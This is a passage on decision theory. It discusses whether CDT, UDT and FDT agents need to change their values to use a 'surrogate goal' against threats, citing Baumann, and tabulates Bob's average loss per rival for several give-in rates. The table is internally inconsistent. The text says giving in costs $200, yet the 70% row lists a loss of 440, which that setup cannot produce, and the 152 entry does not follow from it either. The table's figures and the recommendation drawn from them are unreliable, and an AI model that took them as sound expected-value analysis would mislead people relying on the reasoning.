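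A CDT agent would have to change its values for the surrogate goal to work. Suppose it cares only about Bob's money and Alice threatens to burn $100. Giving in would cost Bob $200 and refusing would cost him nothing, so the agent refuses. Alice can foresee this, so she threatens to run the advertisements instead.

Baumann argues that a UDT agent does not need to change its values. If the best policy by its existing values is to respond to certain threats as though it hated platinum spheres, it will do that. The same should be true of an FDT agent, provided that the threatener's choice of threat depends on what the agent's decision function would output.

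Whether the policy is worth having depends on the alternatives. Suppose one rival in five makes a threat whatever response he expects, while the rest do so only if they expect to profit. Bob's average loss per rival is then:

| How often the agent gives in | Rivals threaten advertisements | Rivals threaten to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 440 | 140 |
| 30% | 152 | 12 |
| Never | 200 | 0 |

Refusing more often and adopting a surrogate both help, and they work well together. Never giving in looks best once the surrogate is in place, but rivals have no reason to accept a surrogate that makes the agent more stubborn. If rivals accept a surrogate only from agents that give in as often as they would without one, a UDT agent should choose the 30% policy, which is the best of the three without a surrogate, and keep to it after adopting one.

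It will then sometimes give up $200 to stop Alice from burning her own money. As with committed revenge, the only reason to do this is the policy behind it.
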